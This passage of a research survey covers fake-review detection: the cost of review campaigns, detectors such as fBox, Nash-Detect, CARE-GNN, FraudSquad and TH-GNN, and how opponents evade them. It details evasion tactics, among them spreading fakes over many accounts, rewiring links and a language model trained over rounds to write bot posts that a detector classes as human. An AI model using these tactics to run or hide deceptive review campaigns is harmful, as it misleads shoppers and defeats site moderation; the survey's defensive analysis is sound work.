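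Cost discourages campaigns of this kind, but some stores would pay enough to run one without cheap accounts. At the rates above, 500 reviews would cost $150 from the cheapest accounts and $2,990 from the best. The store that bought 500 reviews for about $3,000 paid almost exactly the top rate. Part of that money may have gone to agents, so the accounts were not necessarily all highly rated.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a group could probably escape detection by limiting how many campaigns its members join, but they reply that nobody would recruit such expensive accounts and then hardly use them. The organisation they studied priced building up a three-star account at $6, which takes four reviews at $1.50 each to earn back. The argument is persuasive at those prices, but it would be weaker if software reduced the cost to $1.50, because a single paid review would then cover it.

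### Fake praise that follows honest complaints

The amount of fake praise a business buys can also change over time. *On the Temporal Dynamics of Opinion Spamming* (K C and Mukherjee, 2016) followed 70 popular Chicago restaurants on Yelp over five years. Yelp had filtered 6,095 of the restaurants' 46,789 reviews, and the study treated these as fake. About three quarters of the filtered reviews gave four or five stars.

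They grouped the restaurants by how the average rating of these positive fakes developed. In 49 restaurants, fake praise began after about five months and continued steadily. It began after about 14 months in another 17, and after about 30 months in the remaining four. In all three groups, it began while honest one- to three-star reviews were accumulating.

K C and Mukherjee then compared the weekly figures for honest and fake ratings. When a restaurant's honest ratings fell, its fake positive ratings tended to rise within five weeks, a pattern they call buffered spamming. At one restaurant, the honest average dropped steeply from week 9 and the fake ratings rose from week 11. When honest ratings improved, the fake ones tended to fall after a similar delay, which suggests that owners buy fewer fake reviews when their honest ratings improve.

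The timing fits that explanation, but the evidence for cause and effect is modest. The researchers used running averages, which change slowly, and two slow-moving series can easily appear related by chance. An average rating also doesn't measure volume, since a restaurant that buys twice as many five-star reviews may have the same average as before. Fake ratings sometimes moved a week or two before the honest ones. K C and Mukherjee suggest that owners can anticipate trouble, but both ratings could also be responding to some other cause.

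The labels also depend on the accuracy of Yelp's filter. To test it, the researchers predicted each restaurant's future number of honest reviews, first from honest reviews alone and then with the filtered ones included. For restaurants with early fake praise, the average error rose from 3.27 to 3.97 reviews. They take this as a sign that the filtered reviews were misleading, but the error would also rise if Yelp had merely removed reviews by unusual customers.

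If the early pattern is real, many restaurants have no period without fake reviews that a burst detector could use to estimate a normal rate of reviews. A run of honest complaints may be a better sign of when the detector should look closely.

### Real customers as paid reviewers

Between October 2019 and June 2020, He and colleagues observed Amazon sellers recruiting real shoppers in Facebook groups. The shopper bought the product, posted a realistic five-star review and then received a refund through PayPal, so the review carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" mark.

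These reviews cost much more than those on Dianping. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022), which covers the same market, reports that the products had an average price of $33 and that about 15% of sellers' offers also included a commission, averaging about $6. Refunding 40 customers at $33 each would cost about $1,320, although the seller would get part of that back as revenue from the sales.

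Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products that recruited in these groups, compared with 23% for competing products. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, while half of the sellers recruited for six days or less. Most sellers could therefore finish a campaign long before Amazon deleted the reviews.

The sellers were detectable because they relied on the same reviewers. To measure this overlap, He and colleagues linked two products whenever they had a reviewer in common. Their most useful measure was the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a product's neighbours that are also linked to each other. A product with ten neighbours has 45 such pairs, and if 36 of them share reviewers, the coefficient is 0.8. Ordinary products draw their customers from millions of people, so their neighbours are less likely to share reviewers.

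The second most useful measure, eigenvector centrality, is high for products whose neighbours are well connected. These two measures alone gave an AUC of 0.879, almost as good as the 0.890 from all four network measures. All four together caught 79.7% of the products that had bought reviews and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the others.

Those error rates would be a problem on a live site. Sellers had bought reviews for about 36% of the products in the study, which puts precision at about 73%. If sellers had bought reviews for only 5% of a site's products, precision would fall to about 21%, and most of the flagged sellers would be innocent.

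The researchers then tried the approach without labels on Amazon's Home & Kitchen category, which had about 65,000 products and 11 million reviews. An algorithm sorted the products into 20 clusters by their network measures and other data. Two clusters with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of those whose sellers appeared to buy fake reviews. In one of these clusters, 83% of the products had sellers who appeared to buy them. UCLA Anderson Review reports that this analysis flagged about 1,500 products.

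However, nobody had observed these sellers recruiting reviewers. He et al. used their own classifier to identify products whose sellers appeared to have bought reviews, and its two most important features were network measures. It was therefore likely to favour tightly linked clusters whether or not the sellers had bought reviews.

The follow-up *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence. Using only public data, the researchers recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts, 87 involved products that had appeared in the Facebook groups. The other 13 may be false alarms, or their sellers may have recruited elsewhere.

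Overgoor and colleagues also applied the method to a dataset of Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2023. They estimate that nearly one in five of its five-star reviews belonged to a structure with strong signs of recruitment. Some of these reviews may be genuine, since honest customers may have reviewed the same products at the same time.

### What happens when accounts are not reused

Both the Dianping and the Amazon detectors rely on accounts being used more than once. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measures how much this reuse matters. Unlike ElsieDet, its method does not need accounts to be careless, because it finds suspicious periods from the ratings alone.

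For each product and period, the method measures how far the spread of star ratings is from the product's usual pattern, then subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce. It looks at who posted only after this step, when it scores each account by adding up the results for every product and period in which the account posted a review. If a campaign raises the result to 0.3 for each of four products, an account that reviewed all four scores 1.2. An equally active customer would normally score near zero, because positive and negative results tend to cancel out.

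The researchers added invented accounts to real Amazon review histories. They kept the fake ratings the same and changed only how many accounts shared them. As each account posted more of the fake ratings, the AUC rose from 0.500 to 0.797. Guo and colleagues exclude one-off accounts from what the method covers. In those cases it may still show that somebody distorted a product's ratings, but it cannot identify the accounts responsible.

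## Testing a detector against an opponent who knows it

An organiser who learns how a site catches fakes can change tactics. For example, spreading the same fake ratings over more accounts was enough to defeat Guo and colleagues' method. A detector's accuracy on past fakes therefore depends partly on the tactics their organisers happened to use.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the fake reviews from throwaway accounts and 30% of those from established ones. If nine in ten past fakes came from throwaway accounts, its recall on past fakes is 88.5%. If organisers then post half their fakes from established accounts, recall drops to 62.5% without any change to the detector. Past labels can also hide the problem, because many mark only the fakes that an earlier filter caught.

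### Setting up a fair test

A fairer test lets an opponent respond to the detector, so the tester must decide how much the opponent knows. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection*, distinguish opponents who know only which signals a detector measures, those who also assume a simple rule for combining them, and those who know the exact algorithm. For detectors that work on networks, Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, consider whether the opponent knows the detector's settings, its labelled accounts and the whole network. Assuming a well-informed opponent is reasonable, since researchers publish their methods and Yelp displays the reviews it filters.

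The opponent should make only changes that a real organiser could make. *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (Dou, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lets the opponent add reviews but not delete them, because deletions look suspicious and undo earlier gains. Attacks that directly alter text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can be unrealistically strong. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) cites an experiment in which injected text was less effective against graph-based models than directly altered embeddings, and became less effective as it became more readable.

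Some changes are also harder for the opponent to make than others. In one of their tests, Wang and Gong give a weight of 1 to changing a link between two fake accounts, 10 to a link to a genuine account that the opponent has already taken over, and 100 to a link to any other genuine account. The exact figures are arbitrary, but a test that weights every link equally assumes that the opponent can link to genuine accounts as easily as to fake ones.

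Finally, an opponent may succeed by avoiding detection or by moving a product's rating, and doing one does not guarantee the other. *A Robust Opinion Spam Detection Method Against Malicious Attackers in Social Media* (Jalaly Bidgoly and Rahmanian, 2020) simulates a spammer who alternates between honest and unfairly low ratings. An existing method gave the spammer as high a trust score as the honest reviewers, yet its estimate of the product's quality did not move. The paper's own method gave the spammer a lower trust score than the honest reviewers (0.53 against 0.87), but its quality estimate moved by 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation had only three reviewers, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen on a real site.

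### Attacks too small for the main patterns

Some detectors summarise a network by its strongest patterns, such as a large group of accounts that all review the same products. They use singular value decomposition, which splits the table of accounts and products into patterns and gives each one a strength, called its singular value. Computing every pattern in a large network would take too long, so these detectors compute only the strongest, usually fewer than 100.

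Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014), in *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox*, showed that this creates a size threshold. If s accounts all review the same c products, and nothing else, the strength of their pattern is

σ = √(cs)

This follows because the squared strengths of all the patterns add up to the number of links, and a complete block has only one pattern. If the same number of reviews is spread evenly over f accounts, the strength falls to

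σ = s√(c/f)

In a set of 29 million Amazon reviews, the 50th strongest pattern had a strength of 141.6, so a detector that kept 50 patterns could miss 140 accounts that had all reviewed the same 140 products. The average product had 12.5 reviews, and another 140 would greatly change its rating. The agent who sold 50 reviews each to ten products would be far below the threshold, with a strength of 22.4 if the agent used 50 accounts and 10 if the agent used 250 accounts.

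Keeping more patterns lowers the threshold only slowly. In Netflix's ratings, the 50th pattern had a strength of 309.7 and the 100th had 243.4.

fBox, a detector by Shah and colleagues, decomposes the graph of links into patterns and looks for accounts that the strongest patterns capture poorly. All the patterns together reproduce each account's number of links exactly. The strongest patterns alone reproduce only part of that number, and almost none of it for an account in a small, isolated attack. fBox compares accounts that have the same number of links and flags those with the lowest reproduced totals, for example the bottom 1%.

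On 1.5 billion Twitter follower links, that setting flagged about 150,000 accounts. None of them were among the 8,211 accounts flagged by SpokEn, a detector based on the main patterns. The researchers inspected samples of the flagged accounts by hand, and at least 93% looked suspicious. In simulated attacks, fBox still caught more than 80% of the fake followers when half of their links were camouflage.

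A check against outside labels gave a less clear result. Of 1,133 flagged accounts in another sample, 347 (31%) had been suspended by Twitter or identified by Google as spreading malicious links, compared with 6% of the whole sample. Shah and colleagues conclude that Twitter had missed the other 69%, but some of those may have been false alarms.

fBox also flags a fixed share of accounts whether or not an attack has taken place. The hand inspection covered only accounts with at least 20 links, far more than most reviewers have. An honest customer who buys obscure products could look much like a member of a small attack.

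### Keeping the behaviour signals ordinary

Ge and colleagues tested detectors that track a product's reviews by week or month, using signals such as the number of reviews, the change in that number since the previous period, the average rating, how far that average departs from a forecast, and the mix of star ratings. To simulate the opponent, they wrote a program called EMERAL, which searches for a set of fake ratings that will raise the product's average while keeping chosen signals below the 80th percentile of their past values.

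The test measures posting tempo as the number of reviews per period. The busy shop gets 28 reviews in an average week, and the 80th percentile under the Poisson model is 32. A limit of 32 leaves room for about four extra reviews a week, so a campaign of 40 would take ten weeks. At the restaurant with four reviews a month, the same percentile leaves room for about two extra a month, so a campaign of 40 would take 20 months. A detector with this threshold would slow campaigns considerably, but at the busy shop it would also raise an alarm in nearly one out of five weeks without fake reviews.

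The test ignores the timing of reviews within a week or month, so it doesn't cover the individual accounts' posting rhythms that Li and colleagues measured.

Ge and colleagues ran EMERAL on 383 Amazon products and 327 Yelp restaurants. When it controlled only the number of reviews and the average rating, it found a workable set of fake reviews in more than 70% of periods, and those reviews raised ratings effectively. When it also had to keep the mix of star ratings ordinary, it had to include some negative reviews, failed more often, and raised ratings only slightly.

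The researchers used these simulated attacks to train a detector called DETER. They generated nine kinds of attack, each controlling a different combination of signals, and trained one classifier on all of them together. Its AUC for identifying periods with fake reviews was as follows:

| Signals the opponent keeps ordinary | Gain in rating | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | Large | 0.92 | 0.78 |
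| Number of reviews, change in average rating, departure from forecast | Large | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Number of reviews, departure from forecast, mix of stars (five versions) | Small | 0.96–0.98 | 0.95–0.98 |
| A random choice among all nine kinds | Varies | 0.93 | 0.80 |

DETER is most accurate against attacks that bring the opponent little benefit. Its accuracy on the random mixture is a poor predictor of its worst-case accuracy, because an informed opponent would choose the attack in the second row. On Yelp, the simpler method of training a separate classifier for each kind of attack and using the highest score did better against that attack, with an AUC of 0.78.

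Even these figures may be too high. The "clean" examples were periods for which EMERAL had found no workable set of ratings, so they may have differed from the others before anyone added fake reviews. Ge and colleagues argue from DETER's weights that an opponent who read the paper would struggle to evade DETER, but they did not run EMERAL against the finished detector.

They also found that the opponent lost little by guessing the detector's settings wrongly, so keeping the settings secret may not offer much protection. New products were attractive targets because the opponent could estimate normal behaviour from other products' early reviews, and because each fake review had a larger effect on the rating. This fits K C and Mukherjee's finding that fake praise usually starts early.

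### Nash-Detect

Dou and colleagues had the opponent and the detector adapt to each other repeatedly. Their system, Nash-Detect, combines five existing detectors. SpEagle and Fraudar are two of them, and fBox is a third. GANG spreads suspicion through links with a simplified form of belief propagation, and Prior scores accounts and reviews by their behaviour. Each detector l gives a review a score d_l, and Nash-Detect learns a weight q_l for each one. The estimated probability that a review is fake is

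P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ q_l d_l))

The opponent has five strategies. Three use established accounts, and each keeps a different kind of score low (belief propagation, block density or behaviour). In the fourth, the opponent picks established accounts at random, and in the fifth it uses new accounts that post one review each.

The payoff is the estimated effect on a business's revenue of the fake reviews that remain after filtering:

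effect = 0.035 × (change in average rating) + 0.036 × (change in average rating from elite accounts)

The coefficients come from Luca's research on Yelp ratings and restaurant revenue. Dou and colleagues did not have Yelp's list of elite members, so they counted accounts with more than ten reviews as elite.

Suppose a restaurant has 160 genuine reviews averaging 4.0 stars, including ten from elite accounts that average 3.8. If 40 five-star fakes survive, ten of them from elite accounts, the overall average rises by 0.2 and the elite average by 0.6. The rise in the overall average adds 0.7% of baseline revenue and the rise in the elite average adds 2.16%, for a total of about 2.9%. Because three quarters of the effect comes from the elite average, a detector that caught only the 30 fakes from non-elite accounts would have 75% recall but would leave most of the effect.

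The game looks for the detector weights q that give the opponent the smallest payoff when the opponent uses the best mixture of strategies p:

min over q, max over p, of Σ max(0, effect)

The sum runs over the targeted businesses. In each round, the opponent randomly draws a strategy for each target from the current mixture. Nash-Detect ranks all the reviews and removes the top 1%. The opponent then becomes more likely to use the strategies that had larger effects. Nash-Detect divides the remaining effect among the fakes it missed and adjusts its weights to score the most damaging ones higher. Training ran for 50 rounds.

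Dou and colleagues used three sets of Yelp reviews. They removed the reviews of accounts that the datasets labelled as spammers, then added their own fakes, 15 for each target:

| Dataset | Original reviews | Elite accounts under the opponent's control | Targets | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | 67,395 | 100 | 30 | 450 |
| YelpNYC | 359,052 | 400 | 120 | 1,800 |
| YelpZip | 608,598 | 700 | 600 | 9,000 |

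On YelpZip, a detector could remove only about 6,000 reviews under the 1% limit, so even a perfect one would have left at least 30% of the fakes in place.

Before training the combination, the researchers ran each strategy against each detector alone. These are the total effects on YelpChi, where lower is better for the site:

| Opponent's strategy | Fraudar | The other four detectors |
|---|---|---|
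| Low belief-propagation scores | 1.42 | 4.89–4.91 |
| Low block density | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
| Low behaviour scores | 3.07 | 4.90–4.91 |
| Random choice of established accounts | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
| New accounts with one review each | 0.58 | 0.53–0.59 |

Only Fraudar greatly reduced the effect of any strategy that used established accounts, and two of those strategies defeated it too. For most of the detectors, the effect fell very little as recall rose from 0 to 80%.

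That finding may depend heavily on how the researchers calculated the payoff. The new accounts had a total effect of about 0.58, all from the overall average. Subtracting this from 4.90 leaves 4.32 for the elite term, or 0.144 for each of the 30 targets, which means the average elite rating rose by 4.0 stars. A real average can rise that much only by going from one star to five. The calculation therefore probably gives businesses with no elite reviews an elite average of zero. At such a business, one surviving five-star review from an elite account would produce the same elite term as 15 of them, so catching the other 14 would barely reduce the payoff.

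During training, the opponent largely abandoned the single-review accounts and kept switching among the other four strategies. The detector weights stabilized, with a high weight on Fraudar. The final test used a new set of fake accounts and an even mixture of the five strategies. On YelpChi and YelpNYC, the attacks had a smaller average effect against Nash-Detect than against any single detector or an equally weighted combination. On YelpZip, Fraudar alone did better. More of the test accounts there had over 100 reviews, which made their dense blocks easier to find, and Nash-Detect had not been trained for this.

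The result supports combining detectors, but the opponent used the same five strategies in training and testing, so the experiment did not measure protection against a new one. The researchers also did not penalize Nash-Detect for flagging genuine reviews, because they assumed that human inspectors would check every flagged review and restore the genuine ones.

The five strategies also don't include control over posting tempo or generated text, the two things an AI-written, dispersed campaign would vary. In the paper's main experiments, all the fake reviews gave five stars and appeared in one day. A small supplementary test of tempo spread them over five or 15 days, with a mixture of four and five stars, and the effect stayed below the worst case for a single detector. This is mildly encouraging, but the longest campaign was a quarter as long as the shop's 60-day one, and the opponent couldn't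 change its tempo in response to the detector.

### Changing the links around fake accounts

Wang and Gong studied an opponent who changes the links of fake accounts instead of choosing among fixed strategies. They designed the attack for a simplified form of belief propagation in which each account's score is

p_u = q_u + w Σ p_v

Here q_u is the account's starting score, w is the weight of a link, and the sum runs over the account's neighbours. Labelled fakes start with a positive score, labelled genuine accounts with a negative one, and all others with zero. An account whose final score is negative passes as genuine. If w is 0.01 and an unlabelled fake has ten neighbours that score 0.1 each, its score is 0.01. Twenty more links to accounts that score −0.1 would lower its score to −0.01, and the fake would pass.

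The researchers looked for the easiest way to make 100 chosen fake accounts pass as genuine by changing at most 20 links per account. The detector caught all 100 before the attack, but in most tests it missed more than 85% of them afterward. Random changes made it miss at most 6%. On the network of trust between reviewers at Epinions, a product review site, it missed 86% to 92% even when changing a link to a genuine account was counted as 10 or 100 times as hard as changing a link between fakes.

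Hiding the detector's details helped little. When the opponent assumed a link weight 50 times too high, the detector still missed 88% of the fakes on Epinions. An opponent who could see only 20% of the genuine accounts did nearly as well as one who could see them all. The attack also raised the share of genuine accounts wrongly flagged on Epinions from 0% to 10%.

A limit of 20 links is realistic for social networks, since the fakes in Renren's large connected group averaged far more links to genuine users. In a review graph, links are even easier to add because a business doesn't have to agree to a review. But the Epinions fakes were copies of the genuine network with random links added, so the exact percentages may not hold for real campaigns.

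The attack worked less well on graph neural networks, which classify each account from its own features and those of its neighbours. The table shows the share of fakes missed on a Facebook network when every link took the attacker the same effort. Nettack is an earlier attack that other researchers designed for a graph convolutional network, one type of graph neural network.

| Detector | No attack | Wang and Gong's attack | Nettack |
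|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified belief propagation | 0% | 94% | 22% |
| Random walks | 3% | 92% | 33% |
| Graph convolutional network | 5% | 54% | 64% |

Each attack worked best against the kind of detector it was designed for. A detector that survives an attack designed for a different method has therefore passed only a weak test.

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) describes an attack on graph neural networks built to find fraud, including review spam. The attacker adds new accounts whose links and features make a group's existing fakes look genuine. The attacker cannot see inside the detector, but knows the graph and some of the labels, and can practise on a substitute model. The attack outperformed earlier ones on all five real graphs in the study.

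*Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) trains a detector on fake accounts whose links to genuine users are random, then tests it on a network where a fifth of those links target particular users or their neighbours. Other studies could copy this use of different attacks for training and testing.

### Language models as the opponent

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the opponent is a language model that writes posts for Twitter bots. The detector is a graph neural network that uses the posts, account details and follower links. Over four rounds, the researchers trained the language model to write posts that the detector would classify as human-written, and retrained the detector on the new posts.

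The detector's F1 against the language model from the same round fell from 0.851 at the start to 0.792, 0.652, 0.558 and finally 0.550. The paper counts humans, not bots, as the positive class. Retraining helped, since later detectors generally did better than earlier ones across all versions of the language model, but it did not restore the original F1.

Only the bots' text changed during this contest. Their account details and follower links stayed the same, but those signals were not enough to maintain the detector's accuracy once the text became more convincing. The experiment did not test review timing or links between reviewers and products.

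*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) tests a detector on fake profiles from Agent4SR, a system described in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025). Each language-model agent uses an invented personality to choose, rate and review products. This makes the profiles more realistic, but the opponent does not learn from the detector, because the researchers generated the profiles once and reused them throughout the test. *TH-GNN* leaves attacks aimed at the detector's timing signals to future work.

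## Detecting AI-written reviews from text, timing and links together

A campaign has to look ordinary in its wording, timing and links to evade a detector that uses all three together. Recent detectors usually combine these signals in a graph neural network.

### One step of neighbour averaging

In a common design, each review is a node, and links join reviews that share an account or a product. Every review starts with a list of numbers, such as its length, its star rating and how many reviews its account posted that day. One step of the network updates review v like this:

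h_v = σ(A·x_v + B·(1/n) Σ x_u)

Here x_v is the review's own list, the sum runs over its n neighbours u, and σ is a simple non-linear function. A and B are tables of weights learned from labelled examples, whereas Fei and colleagues set the strength of their links by hand. A second step adds information from the neighbours' neighbours, and a final layer turns the result into a probability that the review is fake.

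Suppose each review has only one number, a suspicion score. Its new score is the average of its current score and its neighbours' average score. A bought review and an honest one both start at 0.6 because both accounts posted several reviews in one day. The bought review's neighbours come from the same campaign and average 0.8, so its score rises to 0.70. The honest review's neighbours average 0.15, so its score falls to 0.38.

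Averaging neighbours' scores works badly when most of a fake review's neighbours are genuine. If the bought review has one fake neighbour with a score of 0.8 and 19 genuine ones with scores of 0.15, the average is 0.18. Its new score is 0.39, almost the same as the honest review's.

### How CARE-GNN chooses neighbours

Most fakes on Yelp seem to be in that position. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, linked 45,954 hotel and restaurant reviews in three ways:

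| Link between two reviews | Number of links | Share of a fake's neighbours that are also fake |
|---|---|---|
| Same account | 49,315 | 90% |
| Same business and star rating | 3,402,743 | 5% |
| Same business and month | 573,616 | 5% |

Only the same-account links are a good guide to which reviews are fake, and they make up about 1% of the total, so they will have little effect on a network that treats all links alike. The paper attributes the low shares partly to camouflage and partly to the rarity of fakes, which were 14.5% of the reviews. Because fakes were this rare, most would have mainly genuine neighbours even without camouflage, so the 5% figures are weak evidence that spammers were deliberately hiding.

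The paper's detector, CARE-GNN, drops unhelpful neighbours before it averages the rest. A small classifier estimates how likely each review is to be fake from the review's own features, and two reviews count as similar if their estimates are close. For each kind of link, CARE-GNN keeps only a certain share of a review's neighbours, choosing the most similar ones. The share starts at half. After each round of training, it rises by two percentage points if the kept neighbours have become more similar on average and falls by two if they haven't.

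In the example, the bought review's own estimate is 0.6, so the fake neighbour at 0.8 is closer to it than the genuine ones at 0.15. If CARE-GNN keeps only the closest of the 20 neighbours, the bought review's score returns to 0.70. If it keeps the closest half, nine genuine neighbours remain and the score is only 0.41.

With 40% of the reviews labelled for training, CARE-GNN had an AUC of 0.757 on Yelp, compared with 0.525 for a plain graph convolutional network and 0.621 for the best earlier method, so its filtering of neighbours clearly helped. But SpEagle had already averaged about 0.78 on Yelp data without a neural network, although not on exactly the same reviews.

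CARE-GNN reached 0.897 on Amazon accounts, but the labels were poor. The researchers labelled an account fraudulent if less than 20% of its votes from readers were "helpful". The small classifier did about as well as the whole network on this data, so the links added little.

The filter also depends on the fake review looking at least slightly suspicious by itself. If a well-written fake from an established account starts with a score of 0.15, its score is closest to those of its genuine neighbours, and CARE-GNN would discard the fake neighbour that could have exposed it. AI-written text makes this more likely when the features describe wording.

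### FraudSquad: adding the full text

CARE-GNN used 32 hand-designed features for each Yelp review. FraudSquad, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews*, replaces these with a text embedding from BERT, a small language model. It also marks each review as "normal", "fraud" or "unknown", so that known labels can influence how neighboring reviews are classified. During training, it hides the labels of the reviews it is learning to classify.

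FraudSquad links reviews by the same account, reviews of the same product with the same rating, and reviews of the same product in the same month. Instead of taking a plain average, it uses attention, which gives each neighbour a weight according to how well the two reviews match:

weight of neighbour j = exp(match with j) / Σ exp(match with k)

The sum runs over all the neighbours k. If the one fake neighbour has a match of 3 and the 19 genuine ones have 0, the fake neighbour gets 51% of the weight, instead of the 5% it would get in a plain average. This raises the neighbours' combined score from 0.18 to 0.48. A learned gate sets how much of the neighbours' information to mix with the review's own. FraudSquad repeats the process once and then classifies the review.

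No public dataset had AI-written spam posted from accounts with histories, so Liu and colleagues made three. They started with 86,758 Amazon reviews from 2022 and chose 500 products with low ratings and few reviews. A language model wrote five positive reviews of each product, using its description and first genuine review. Each dataset used a different model: Qwen2 (72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) or a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

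The simulated spammer took over real accounts, favouring active ones, and posted two five-star fake reviews from each. This makes the test harder because every fake came from an account with ordinary past reviews, as an elite sybil's fakes would.

The table gives precision and recall on these datasets and on two collections of human-written spam. The text-only method is a recurrent neural network.

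| Test data | Fakes | Text only | CARE-GNN | FraudSquad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Qwen2 | 2.8% | 48% / 56% | 44% / 48% | 92% / 99% |
| Amazon, Llama 3 | 2.8% | 69% / 57% | 46% / 49% | 91% / 98% |
| Amazon, distilled DeepSeek | 2.8% | 76% / 58% | 48% / 51% | 89% / 96% |
| Yelp hotels | 13.3% | 13% / 2% | 19% / 21% | 34% / 38% |
| Chinese question-and-answer site | 34.2% | 33% / 5% | 68% / 60% | 99.9% / 88% |

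On the AI-written sets, FraudSquad came close to the best possible precision. It flagged the top-ranked 3% of reviews when 2.8% were fake, so even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of about 93%. But the researchers chose 3% because they knew how many fakes they had added. If only 0.5% of a site's reviews were fake, flagging 3% would give a precision of at most 17%.

FraudSquad trained on labels for 1% of the reviews, or 0.1% on the Chinese site. It used another 9% (9.9% on the Chinese site) for validation, which also requires labels, so it needed labels for 10% of the reviews in total.

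The Yelp result is much worse, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. This set has only 5,854 reviews, so labelling 1% gives about 59 reviews, roughly eight of them fake. The labels also come from Yelp's filter. CARE-GNN's AUC was 0.548 on this set, compared with 0.713 in its own paper, which used 5% of a much larger Yelp set. FraudSquad was still the best method on the Yelp hotel reviews, with precision about two and a half times the 13.3% expected from random flagging.

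### What FraudSquad's test left out

The simulated spammer posted every fake within five days of the product's first genuine review. Most fakes for one product therefore fell in the same month, and the product had few genuine reviews for them to be linked to. If a product has five fake and two genuine five-star reviews, each fake has six neighbours with the same rating, and four of them are fake.

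In a dispersed campaign at a busy shop, by contrast, most of a fake's neighbours would be genuine. If the shop with four genuine reviews a day buys 40 five-star ones and they all appear in one month, about 25% of a fake's same-month neighbours are fake. If they are spread evenly over two months, the share drops to about 14%. Links between reviews with the same rating have no time limit, so dispersal doesn't break them, but they also connect fakes to old genuine reviews. If half of a year's 1,460 genuine reviews gave five stars, only 5% of a fake's same-rating neighbours would be fake.

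FraudSquad's attention could still pick out those few neighbours, but nobody has shown that it would. Spreading out the posts would also remove many of the links in *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection*, because it joins reviews with the same product and rating only if they appear within the same week.

The test also didn't include fakes from a model absent from the training data. Within each dataset, the same model wrote the training and test fakes, with the same instructions, so FraudSquad could learn patterns in that model's writing. The researchers could have trained it on Llama 3's fakes and tested it on Qwen2's, since the genuine reviews were the same in all three datasets, but they don't report such a test.

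The genuine reviews also date from 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year, so almost all of them were human-written. Almost every AI-written review in the data was therefore spam, and a detector could do well by recognising AI writing, even if it couldn't recognise a campaign. On today's review sites, such a detector would flag honest people who write with AI.

Finally, FraudSquad classifies unlabelled reviews within a complete network, so it can use links to reviews that appeared after the one it is classifying. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) questions this practice in Bitcoin fraud research, where all four graph neural network results it audited used the full network during training. A live site trying to stop a fake review on the day it appears will have far fewer linked reviews to examine.

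### TH-GNN: using exact times

FraudSquad's only information about timing is whether two reviews fall in the same month. TH-GNN, the detector by Swarup and colleagues, uses exact timestamps and classifies accounts instead of reviews. It has three main inputs:

- The graph joins accounts, reviews and products. It uses different attention weights for each kind of link, and a term for the time between events.
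- The text input averages the embeddings of everything the account has written, and separately those of the descriptions of the products it reviewed.
- The timing input is the sequence of gaps between the account's reviews, on a logarithmic scale. A recurrent network reads the gaps in order, much as Li and colleagues' hidden Markov model did on Dianping.

The tests used film ratings from MovieLens, two sets of Amazon reviews and one from Yelp. They covered five ways of generating fake profiles, including Agent4SR's language-model agents. TH-GNN averaged an F1 of 0.825 on the agent-written profiles, compared with 0.716 for SemanticShield, the best text-only method.

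When the researchers removed the timing information from TH-GNN, average F1 fell by 5.1 points, from 0.872 to 0.821. Removing the text lowered it by 3.3 points. These figures are averages over five kinds of attack. Only one used a language model to write reviews, and for that one, text was the most important input. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the dates of the fake reviews. If they placed the fakes close together, the 5.1 points measure how well TH-GNN detects the bursts they created. Timing could be much less useful against accounts that post at ordinary intervals, which the paper doesn't test.

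There is a more basic problem with the reported scores. On MovieLens, TH-GNN caught 83% of the agent-written profiles and wrongly flagged 4.4% of genuine users. These are averages over three tests, with fake profiles equal to 0.5%, 1% and 5% of the genuine users. The table shows what those rates would mean for 1,000 genuine users:

| Fake accounts added | Fakes caught | Genuine users flagged | Precision | F1 |
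|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 44 | 9% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 44 | 16% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 41.5 | 44 | 49% | 0.61 |

The paper reports an F1 of 0.806 for five fakes per 1,000 genuine users, which is impossible at these error rates. Averaging over the three tests doesn't explain the difference, because a similar mismatch appears in the experiment that removed inputs one at a time, where all the figures come from the 1% setting. The full model there had 89.6% recall and a 4.1% false-alarm rate, which give an F1 of 0.30, but the paper reports 0.872. An F1 of about 0.82 at the MovieLens error rates would require nearly one account in five to be fake. The researchers may have scored the detector on a sample with many more fakes, but they don't describe one.

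Other results are also hard to explain. For each kind of attack, TH-GNN's average false-alarm rate is identical to three decimal places on all four datasets, even though one covers films and another restaurants. SemanticShield has an F1 of 0.71 to 0.80 on MovieLens, which has no review text to analyse. The paper also gives every fake profile a budget of 10% of the catalogue. On the Amazon books data that would be 15,200 titles, whereas genuine users averaged about nine reviews and the paper's introduction describes agents that write only 10 to 20 reviews.

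TH-GNN's design is sensible, but these scores are not good evidence that it works on AI-written campaigns. Someone would need to rerun the published code and report how many fake and how many genuine accounts each test included.

### Reviewer groups and new products

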